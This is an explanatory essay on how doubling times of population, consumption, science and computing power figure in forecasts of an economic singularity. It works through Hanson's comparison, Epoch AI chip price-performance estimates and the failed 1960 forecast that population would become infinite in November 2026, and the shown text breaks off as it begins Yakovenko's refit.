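# Doubling times of population, consumption, science and computing power in forecasts of an economic singularity

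## The four doubling times and the question they raise

An economic singularity is a hypothetical period in which the world economy grows many times faster than it ever has. People who discuss the idea usually start from computers, whose power has grown far faster than the economy, and ask whether the rest of the economy could grow as fast. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, framed the question with four doubling times. He wrote that over the previous few centuries population had doubled roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15, while computing power had doubled roughly every two years for half a century.

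Hanson was answering technology enthusiasts who speculated that economic growth would soon "match or even greatly exceed" the growth of computing. He suspected that they had seen computing speed and communication bandwidth rise, loosely assumed that most of the economy is fundamentally computation and communication, and concluded that the economy must come to double as quickly. He thought this ignored bottlenecks, the slowly improving inputs that limit overall growth. He doubted that any single technology could bring such growth quickly, though he thought all new technologies together might in about a century and a half. Such speculation continued after the 1990s. The Foresight Institute's later essay *Singularity, part 2* forecasts that world economic growth will rise from roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, over about a decade, sometime between the 2020s and the 2040s.

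### From doubling times to percentages

A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g is e^(gT) times as large after T years. Setting that multiple equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

"Continuous" means that growth compounds at every instant, but most published figures are annual rates. If a quantity is F times as large after one year, its annual growth rate is F − 1 and its doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln F. Hanson's figures convert as follows.

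| Series | Doubling time (years) | Continuous rate | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| Consumption per person | 35 | 1.98% | 2.0% |
| Total consumption (the two above combined) | 23.3 | 2.97% | 3.0% |
| Scientific progress | 15 | 4.62% | 4.7% |
| Computing power | 2 | 34.7% | 41.4% |

Hanson did not give the third row, total consumption, but it follows from the first two. Total consumption is population times consumption per person, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. It is the row to compare with computing for questions about the whole economy, and on these numbers economic growth would have to rise about twelvefold to match computing's growth rate. The two rate columns barely differ for slow growth but are almost seven percentage points apart for computing, so 35% a year in one source and 41% in another may describe the same two-year doubling.

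The doubling times are rounded, which hides a good deal of change. In an appendix table, Hanson puts annual growth in consumption per person at about zero in 1750 (a figure he calls very crude), 0.8% in 1825 and 1.3% in 1905, reaching 2.0% only in 1995. If the growth rate changed steadily between those dates, consumption per person rose roughly fourteenfold from 1750 to 1995, whereas doubling every 35 years would have given a 128-fold rise. So the 35-year figure describes the 20th century, especially its later part, better than it does "the last few centuries".

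The computing figure has the same problem. Hanson linked it to work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Power and Presence* (1998) reported that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Moravec's chart plots power per unit of cost, so it measures price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. A fast fall in the price of one product is different from fast growth in everything people produce.

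### A decade at computing's pace

If the world economy doubled every two years, it would be 32 times as large after ten years. Population, growing at Hanson's rate, would increase by about 10%, so the average person would have 29 times as much. Someone who began the decade consuming $30,000 of goods and services a year would end it consuming about $870,000, at unchanged prices. At the 35-year doubling time, the same person would reach about $36,600 after ten years and would need about 170 years to reach $870,000.

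Daily life would be hard to recognise well before the tenth year. A student who started a four-year degree would graduate into an economy four times the size of the one the course was designed for. If buildings and machines multiplied as fast as output, at least half of them would be under two years old at any time. People could not use 29 times as much of everything they already buy, so most of the increase would have to consist of better goods, or goods that did not exist when the decade began. The 29-fold increase is also an average, so some people could gain enormously while others gained very little.

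### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All of this assumes exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, with a doubling time that stays the same.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Years to the next doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The size is finite at every date, however long the table runs. Some enthusiasts had a different curve in mind. *Singularity*, a message Hanson (1998) sent to a mailing list that September, quoted what he considered the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth, by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this argument, researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once computers of human ability do the research, they also need two years of their own working time for each doubling. But after one doubling they run twice as fast, so the next takes one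 calendar year and the one after that takes six months.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Years to the next doubling | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The intervals 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on add up to 4 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 4 and its size goes to infinity as year 4 approaches. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so doubling times shrink. The smooth curve 4 / (4 − t), with t in years, passes through the same points, and its growth rate is always a quarter of its current size.

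Aghion, Jones and Jones give the general case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The level of technology, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^(1+φ), so its growth rate is A^φ. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above zero, A passes every finite value before the date t* = 1 / (φ A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. A smaller φ makes this date later.

The Foresight Institute essay objects that positive feedback loops produce exponentials and never singularities. This is mathematically wrong, since it holds only when φ is exactly zero. The objection is stronger as a claim about physics, because no real quantity becomes infinite. If a model reaches infinity at some date, it must have stopped describing the world by then, though it may still describe the years before that date quite well.

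Hanson argued that the evidence did not fit Yudkowsky's rule. If the speed of progress depended on humanity's total thinking power, computers should have started improving much earlier, because humanity had been growing for a long time. If it depended on the number of people doing hardware research, doubling that number next year should make hardware improve twice as fast, and Hanson did not expect it would. Doubling times do shrink in Moravec's figures, but much less than Yudkowsky's rule implies. Computing power grew about a hundredfold over the 1980s, with a doubling time of 18 months, yet the doubling time only halved between the 1970s and the late 1990s. However, Yudkowsky's rule concerned a time when computers do the research themselves, so records from a time when humans did it are only an indirect test.

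### Whether one thing can replace another

Fast growth in computing affects the whole economy only to the extent that computing can replace other things. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one input or good replaces another as their relative prices change. For small changes, it is the percentage change in the ratio of the amounts used divided by the percentage change in the price ratio that causes it, ignoring the sign.

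If the price of coffee halves relative to tea, and people respond by drinking four times as much coffee per cup of tea, the elasticity is 2, because a twofold price change has produced a 2², or fourfold, change in relative quantities. Spending on coffee relative to tea doubles. If coffee instead halves in price relative to milk, people who take milk in their coffee may drink more coffee, but they also want more milk. If the ratio of coffee to milk rises by only 20%, the elasticity is about 0.26, and spending on coffee relative to milk falls by 40%.

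When the elasticity of substitution between two goods is above 1, the one that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending. When it is below 1, that share shrinks and the more expensive good comes to dominate the budget. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls to 1/32 of its starting level in ten years. Spending on computing relative to everything else would then rise 32-fold with an elasticity of 2, but fall by more than 80% with an elasticity of 0.5.

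Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that the answer depends on how well information can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour, energy and materials. If it substitutes well, growth rises, perhaps enormously. If it substitutes poorly, both in production and in what consumers buy, rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy. As he puts it, consumers may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". Growth without an upper limit requires easy substitution in production. Easy substitution among consumer goods can at most raise consumption growth to the rate of its fastest-improving sector.

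### What people mean by a singularity

Writers use "singularity" to mean several different things, which explains some of their disagreements. In the strict mathematical sense, an economic singularity occurs when output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic table. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. In their milder Type I, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. In one of their examples, machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, and the growth rate climbs exponentially.

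Other definitions have the advantage of setting an observable threshold. Nordhaus also discusses unbounded growth, but he dates the singularity to when economic growth crosses 20% a year, a doubling time of 3.8 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as world product rising by more than 30% a year, which means doubling in 2.6 years or less. World product is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30% threshold but measure growth from the highest level world product has previously reached. This excludes rebounds, which should not count as a singularity. If a catastrophe cut world product from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 81 the next year, it would have grown by 35% but would still be below its earlier peak.

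Hanson uses "explosive" without a numerical threshold, to mean growth in consumption per person far above the rate at which people discount the future, which he puts at about 3% a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the shape of the growth curve. Under its definition, growth becomes explosive when feedback from technology and from higher output is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. An economy could meet that condition while still growing at 4% a year, or fail it while growing at a steady 35%.

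The thresholds of 20% and 30% are both below the 41% growth rate of computing power in Hanson's comparison, so an economy could pass either one and still grow more slowly than computing power.

The remaining sense of the word does not involve a growth rate. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human, a point "where our models must be discarded". He expected this within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Aghion and colleagues read his forecast as one of the infinite kind, but the essay has no equation for output and describes "an exponential runaway". Superhuman machines might well speed up the economy, but a forecast of when they will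 arrive does not establish by how much, which needs a separate argument.

### What keeping pace would mean

Hanson asked whether the economy could grow as fast as computing, which could mean for a few years or permanently. If output doubled every two years for five years, the economy would be about 5.7 times as large, and growth could then return to 3%. If output kept doubling at that rate, after a century it would have doubled fifty times and the economy would be about a quadrillion times its present size.

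The two readings need different evidence. One large wave of automation might be enough for a burst. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating many tasks within a short period could cause a surge in output, possibly a temporary one. A permanent match would require that no slow-growing input ever becomes the limit, which depends on the elasticity of substitution. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, distinguishes a lasting step up in the growth rate from either type of explosion. Its precedent for such a step is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. A permanent match with computing's steady two-year doubling would be a much larger step of this kind, and output would stay finite at every date. The other half of the speculation, that growth might "greatly exceed" computing's, can lead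 to hyperbolic curves.

The growth rates of output and computing could also meet because computing slowed down, but that would not make anyone richer. The enthusiasts Hanson was answering meant the computing growth of their own day, so output would have to double every two years to match it, regardless of how computing growth changes later.

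## How to estimate a doubling time and compare it with others

The same series can give quite different doubling times, depending on which years someone picks and how they fit the growth rate. The steps of a careful estimate, in order, are to choose the quantity, unit and window of years, plot the logarithm, estimate the growth rate, find an interval around it, check whether the rate changed during the window, and report the window with the result. A good worked example is a recent series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, on the performance per dollar of AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Epoch found that it grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

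### Quantity, unit and window

Epoch divides the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, excluding the rest of the server. Performance is the peak speed on the specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The result is an average weighted by spending, so popular chips dominate it. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. Part of that gap comes from pricing, since Epoch counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

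The unit is constant 2025 dollars; in nominal dollars, the growth rate is 45%. Removing inflation lowers the growth of anything measured in dollars, such as world product, but raises the growth of performance per dollar, because the dollar is in the denominator. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page specifies constant prices for most growth rates, whereas *Calculation methods*, from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, specifies current prices for monetary values unless a table states otherwise.

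Epoch starts the window in 2023 because earlier sales data are sparse, and ends it in the last quarter of 2025 because later estimates are incomplete. The twelve quarterly values have eleven gaps between them, so the growth took place over 2.75 years, though it is easy to divide by three years by mistake.

### Plotting and fitting

Epoch's table lists each chip's performance per dollar and the spending on it. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion at a performance of 0.63, $1.83 billion at 0.80 and $1.19 billion at 1.28, where 1 stands for Nvidia's H100 chip at its 2025 price. Weighting by spending gives 0.92. The same sum for every quarter produces this series:

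| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

The next step is to plot the logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes cover equal distances, so exponential growth makes a straight line whose slope is the continuous growth rate. If the growth rate keeps rising, as it does in hyperbolic growth, the line curves upwards. The chip series runs nearly level for six quarters, climbs steeply for four and then flattens in the last one.

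The simplest estimate uses only the two endpoints:

g = ln(X_end / X_start) / years = ln(2.32 / 0.92) / 2.75 ≈ 0.338

This is a rise of 40% a year, with a doubling time of 2.05 years.

The alternative is log-linear regression, which fits the line ln X = a + bt through all the points by least squares. The annual growth rate is then e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. Applied to the twelve values above, it gives b ≈ 0.399, which reproduces Epoch's 49% and 1.7 years. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage fails at this speed. It would give 1.4 years.)

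The two methods disagree by nine percentage points because they average the eleven quarter-to-quarter changes with different weights. The endpoint method gives every change a weight of 9.1%, while regression gives the middle change 12.6% and the first and last only 3.8% each. In this series, growth was slow at both ends, with a fall of about 5% in the first change and a rise of about 2.5% in the last. Regression gives these two changes less weight, so its estimate is higher.

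Endpoint estimates are also sensitive to the dates chosen. Starting one quarter later raises the estimate from 40% to 48%. The World Bank uses least squares where a series is long enough and endpoints for some demographic series. It warns that an endpoint rate ignores the values in between, and that a least-squares rate may not match the growth between any two dates. Endpoints are the right choice for measuring how much chips improved between two dates, but regression is usually better for estimating a typical rate over the period.

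### How wide the interval should be

Epoch's 90% interval for growth runs from 36% a year, a doubling time of 2.3 years, to 66% a year, a doubling time of 1.4 years. Epoch estimated the interval by bootstrap resampling, which draws many new samples from the data, refits the line to each and records how much the slope varies.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the quarters' distances from the line are not independent of one another. The first two quarters lie above the line, the next six below it and the last four above it again. Twelve quarters that move together in blocks carry less information than twelve independent observations. The textbook formula gives nearly the same interval, 36% to 64%, but it also assumes that each quarter's distance is independent of the last.

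In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each period's change is a fixed average rate plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, whereas in the regression model the series keeps returning to one fixed line. Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the known costs. On average, the random walk forecasts were more accurate than those from a regression on time, especially over short horizons.

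In the random-walk model, the estimated drift is the average change, which equals the endpoint estimate. For the chip series, the average quarterly change in the logarithm is 0.085 and its standard deviation is 0.096. The standard error of the drift is therefore 0.096 / √11, or 0.029 a quarter, and the 90% interval for annual growth runs from about 14% to 73%. The doubling time could therefore be between 1.3 and 5.4 years. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one period to the next, which would widen the interval further.

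Forecasts need a wider range still. For a random walk the variance of the forecast error is

K² (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of one period's change, τ is the number of periods ahead and m is the number of past changes. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. For the end of 2027, eight quarters beyond the data, the central forecast for the chip series is 4.6 and the 90% range, with a small allowance for having estimated K, is 2.4 to 8.7. The bottom of that range would mean almost no progress in two years.

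Growth estimates are much more precise over longer periods. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, it estimated 4.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

### Checking for a break

According to Epoch AI, chip price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate at which doubling takes about twelve years, and then roughly doubled each year. The 1.7-year doubling time for the whole period therefore doesn't match the growth rate before or after mid-2024.

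A common way to check for a break is the Chow test, which compares the fit of two separate lines with that of one. Fitting separate lines to the first and last six quarters of the chip series reduces the squared error by 88%. The test statistic is about 29, well above the 8.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. This overstates the certainty, because the errors are correlated and anyone who picks mid-2024 as the break has already seen the data, but the change is too large to ignore.

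The growth rate may have been rising steadily all along. Adding a squared time term, which allows for this, removes 78% of the squared error, but twelve points are too few to distinguish the two descriptions with much confidence. Growth fell from 16% in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.5% in the fourth, which is evidence against steady acceleration.

The better explanation is a product cycle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had no recorded sales in the third quarter of 2024 but accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025. They offer roughly twice the performance per dollar of the H100, so the average rose quickly while buyers were switching and more slowly once most had switched. A longer comparison supports this explanation. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is again close to 49% a year over roughly nine years.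 This compares only two chips from one company, but it suggests that 49% is a fair average across product generations and that neither 6% nor 100% is a good rate to extrapolate.

Farmer and Lafond find several clear breaks in their data, but conclude that breaks are not so large or so common as to make forecasting useless. A full report of the chip result would still mention the break in its trend. Performance per constant dollar of AI chips sold, averaged by spending, doubled every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3) in a log-linear fit from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then doubled about once a year.

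### Adding and subtracting growth rates

Many comparisons combine two series. When one quantity multiplies another, their continuous growth rates add, as those of population and consumption per person did, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The reciprocals of the doubling times add too:

1/T = 1/70 + 1/35 = 3/70, so T = 23.3 years.

Adding the annual percentage growth rates of two quantities only approximates the growth of their product, and the approximation is poor when growth is as fast as it is in computing. Between the endpoints of the chip series, performance per dollar grew by 40% a year and spending by 173%. Their product, the total performance bought, grew by 284% a year, well above the 213% that adding the percentages would give. The continuous growth rates, 0.338 and 1.006, add correctly to 1.344.

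For a ratio, the rates subtract. If X doubles every T_X years and Y every T_Y years, X/Y doubles in

T = 1 / (1/T_X − 1/T_Y).

If computing power doubles every 2 years and total consumption every 23.3, the ratio of computing power to consumption doubles every 2.19 years and grows about 24-fold in a decade. If the world economy doubled every 15 years instead, the ratio would take 2.31 years to double. Uncertainty about computing power matters much more. Epoch's interval for its doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which gives a doubling time for the ratio of about 1.5 to 2.6 years.

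### Why the world economy doubles in 23, 20 or 15 years

Hanson gives or implies three doubling times for the whole economy. His rounded doubling times for population and consumption per person, 70 and 35 years, combine to 23.3 years. His 1995 growth rates for the same two quantities, 1.4% and 2.0%, combine to about 20 years. Elsewhere he says world product doubles every 15 years. That figure rests on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, whose components explain most of the gap. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, multiplied population by output per person, then added a fourfold increase in output per person between 1800 and the present to reflect goods that did not exist in 1800. He called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it.

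| Basis | Population (% a year) | Per person (% a year) | New goods (% a year) | Total (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, rounded doubling times | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | 3.0 | 23.3 |
| Hanson, 1995 rates | 1.4 | 2.0 | – | 3.4 | 20.4 |
| De Long, 1950–2000, unadjusted | 1.8 | 2.1 | – | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| De Long, 1950–2000, preferred | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 15.0 |

Growth per person is almost the same in every row. Population accounts for the difference between 23 and 18 years, because it grew much faster in the late 20th century than over the previous few centuries. The new-goods adjustment accounts for the rest. (World product also includes investment, so it can outgrow consumption for a while if people save more.)

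Hanson's 15-year doubling time comes from a fitted model rather than from two endpoints. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world product as a sum of four exponential terms, each with its own doubling time. The fastest term doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Until that term is much larger than the others, the total doubles more slowly, so on Hanson's fitted numbers the whole economy was doubling only about every 25 years in 1903. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message announcing the work, Hanson wrote that the economy doubles every 15 years in a mode that "has lasted about a century". Readers could easily take 15 years as the century's average, but De Long's preferred series doubled about every 19 years between 1900 and 2000.

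The choice of formula matters even more here than the choice of window. When Hanson fitted the same data with a formula he preferred, which allows gradual transitions between modes, the doubling time of the industrial mode fell to 6.3 years because, he explained, the economy was still in the middle of a long transition towards that mode. So the 15-year figure describes 1950 to 2000 reasonably well but is a much weaker guide to any underlying rate.

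### Errors in comparing doubling times

The most common mistake is to compare doubling times measured over centuries with ones measured over decades, as Hanson does with his four figures. Recomputing the slower series over the same period as the faster one reveals the error. In De Long's tables, population doubled about every 80 years between 1750 and 2000, but every 38 years between 1950 and 2000. Using De Long's unadjusted growth for 1950 to 2000, economic growth would have to rise about ninefold to match computing, instead of the twelvefold that Hanson's rounded figures imply.

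Confusing a stock with a flow is harder to spot, because the wording is often loose. Epoch AI once described total available computing capacity as growing 3.3-fold a year, but it had fitted that rate to the capacity of chips sold each quarter, which is a flow. A unit such as "per quarter", or a verb such as "sold" or "shipped", usually indicates a flow. Stock and flow grow at the same rate only once growth has been steady for some time. In the chip series above, the performance sold in 2025 was 3.1 times that sold in 2024, while the accumulated total rose about 3.5-fold during 2025. That total counts only chips sold since 2023 and assumes that none were retired. Installed capacity is usually the better series to compare with world product, which is a flow, because all the installed chips contribute to the computation performed in a year.

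Words such as "largest" or "frontier" show that a series tracks a record. For example, Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A record can never fall, and one company can break it by putting more of its chips on a single site, even if the world's total number of chips does not change. World product is a total and consumption per person is an average, so the economic counterpart of a record would be something like the income of the richest country.

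A series measured "per dollar" is a price series, and people often compare it with a quantity. Moravec's computing figures are a price series, for example, while total consumption is a quantity. In the chip data, the choice between the two changes the doubling time about fourfold. Measured between the first and last data points, performance per dollar doubled about every two years, while the total performance bought doubled about every six months because spending was rising fast. Neither figure gives computing's share of the economy, which depends only on spending.

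Finally, a rate measured during a surge is high but does not last. An estimate may have this problem if it uses a short window that begins just before a jump, which can be checked by moving the start date. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about 6-fold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The newer estimate, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page dates to October 29, 2026, puts the doubling time at nine months, compared with seven months in the earlier fit that included the surge. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect another lull between chip generations. Over ten years, annual additions would grow about 60 million-fold at the 2023 rate and about 9,500-fold at the later rate.

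## Population growth and the failed forecast for 2026

Population has the longest doubling time and the longest record of Hanson's four series. In 1960 three researchers extrapolated its shrinking doubling times to a singularity in November 2026. That date has passed, so their forecast of infinite growth can now be compared with what happened.

### Where population figures come from

Modern population figures start from censuses. A census misses some people and soon goes out of date, so demographers combine it with surveys, migration estimates and records of births and deaths. To estimate population from 1950 to 2024, the United Nations used more than 1,900 censuses, nearly 3,200 sample surveys and registration data from 169 countries (Wilmoth 2024, *Overview of the World Population Prospects 2024*).

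Historians estimate the populations of earlier centuries by working backwards from the first reliable count, using parish registers, tax rolls and lists of households. A tax roll of 100,000 households implies 400,000 people if the average household had four members and 500,000 if it had five, and it leaves out everyone who paid no tax. Most countries have no such records for most centuries, so compilers of world totals fill the gaps by interpolating between dates and borrowing growth rates from similar regions.

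Prehistory left no written records, so archaeologists count settlements and dated remains, or multiply the habitable area by the number of people per square kilometre that hunting or early farming could feed. Geneticists use differences in the DNA of living people to estimate an "effective" population size, which is the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would produce the same variation. This is usually far below the true number of people, and converting one to the other requires another uncertain assumption.

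The published estimates of world population compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BCE, from 170 million to 400 million for the year 1, and from about 0.8 billion to 1.1 billion for 1800. These ranges show how far experts disagree and are not statistical intervals. The true uncertainty may be wider, because many estimates draw on the same few sources. The doubling time between the year 1 and 1800 comes out between 660 and 1,760 years, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses.

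Long population series also join different sources. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) describes a widely used series that takes its figures from one historical database up to 1799, another up to 1949 and the United Nations after that. Joining sources can make the growth rate appear to change when it did not.

### The 1960 equation

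Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that a falls as a population grows, because its members compete for food and space. The population then levels off, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards (economists later developed a related theory, that more people produce more ideas). They therefore let a rise with population:

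a = a₀ N^(1/k), so dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the general equation for hyperbolic growth from earlier, with φ = 1/k. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k,

where C is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The researchers fitted this curve by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

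Because k is so close to 1, population on this curve doubles whenever the time left to t₀ halves. If T is the time to the next doubling and k is exactly 1, then

C / (t₀ − t − T) = 2C / (t₀ − t), so T = (t₀ − t) / 2.

With 60 years left, the next doubling takes 30 years, the one after that takes 15, and so on. For k = 0.99, the exact fraction is 1 − 2^(−1/k), or 0.503. (The article prints 0.445, which does not follow from its own equation.)

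The usual formula, ln 2 divided by the growth rate, overestimates the doubling time on a hyperbolic curve. The growth rate on the curve is k / (t₀ − t), so the formula gives about 0.70 of the time left until t₀. The formula applies only when the growth rate is constant, but on this curve the rate rises before the doubling is complete.

| Date | Years left | Continuous growth rate | ln 2 / growth rate | Time to next doubling | Population on the curve |
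|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 66.9 | 1.5% | 47 years | 34 years | 2.8 billion |
| Start of 2016 | 10.9 | 9.1% | 7.6 years | 5.5 years | 17 billion |
| End of 2025 | 0.87 | 114% | 7 months | 5 months | 205 billion |

In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) rounds the times until the next doubling to 30 years, five years, and six months.

### What the date meant

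The stated error of ±5.5 years puts the singularity between 2021 and 2032. The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day, November 13, was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The 5.5 years measure how far the date could move because of scatter in the data, if the equation is right. They don't account for a change in how population grows. Even if the equation holds, the date may be less certain than this. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and that all three dates fit the data reasonably well.

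Von Foerster and colleagues reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true in calendar years but not in doublings. On their curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

The article's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", so it was not an outright prediction that population would become infinite. The article also runs the curve backwards for fun, which places the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Its serious proposal is a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population constant by cutting the average family to just over two children. The article says this would be extraordinarily difficult.

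The press was less careful. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". The follow-ups Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* include a 1962 reply by the three authors, with a title that contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". In demography, a projection is a calculation of what follows from an assumption, and a forecast is a projection whose assumption the author also accepts.

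### What happened

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the population on that date as about 8.3 billion. Solving the 1960 equation for round population figures shows when its curve diverged from the actual population.

| Population | Date on the 1960 curve | Approximate actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
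| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

The real population was ahead of the curve for about three decades, hence the title of Umpleby's 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993. By mid-2024 the curve had reached 76 billion people, about nine times the real number.

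The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, at slightly over 2% a year, as Shendruk notes. This was faster than the curve's 1.6% at the time, so the actual population moved ahead of the curve. From then on the real growth rate fell while the curve's rate kept rising. In 1995 the curve implied growth of 3.1% a year, more than double the 1.4% that Hanson gives for that year, but its population figure was still within a few per cent of the actual population. Someone comparing only population totals would therefore have seen no problem almost thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

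Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts global fertility at over five children per woman in the 1960s and 2.3 today. Famine and overcrowding had little to do with the slowdown. The 1960 article was broadly right that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations.

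### A doubling that may never come

*World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still lists as its current edition in late 2026, estimates that the world had 8.2 billion people in 2024. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its figures imply growth of about 0.84% in 2026, or roughly 70 million people. At that rate, population would double in about 83 years, compared with 38 years at the average rate of 1950 to 2000.

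The UN expects the world's population to peak about a quarter above its 2024 level, well short of doubling. The doubling time, ln 2 divided by the growth rate, lengthens as growth slows. The UN's projected increase of about 1.8 billion people by 2054 corresponds to average growth of 0.65% a year and a doubling time of 106 years. At the peak, growth is zero and the doubling time is infinite. After that, the formula gives a negative number, whose absolute value is the time the population would take to halve.

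The growth rate doesn't have this problem, because it passes through zero, so it is the better figure for combining population with other series. If consumption per person keeps growing at Hanson's 2% a year, total consumption now grows at about 2.8% and doubles in 25 years. When population stops growing, total consumption will grow at 2% and double in 35 years. Slower population growth therefore widens the gap between the economy and computing, unless consumption per person grows faster.

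UN population projections have changed quickly. In 2013 the UN put the chance of a peak this century at around 30%, and the figure is now 80%. Its 2019 revision projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100 and still rising, while its 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, according to Our World in Data. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, finds that population could peak even earlier, at 8.9 billion by 2053.

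A peak within the next few years is much less likely, because today's population is young. Even if women have only about two children each, births will exceed deaths while large numbers of young people reach childbearing age. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion of the population increase projected by 2054 to this momentum.

### Yakovenko's new fit

Yakovenko revisits the 1960 equation with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N instead of the population N. The plot is a straight line falling to zero at the singularity if population growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, so any departure is easy to see. He finds four periods in the data.

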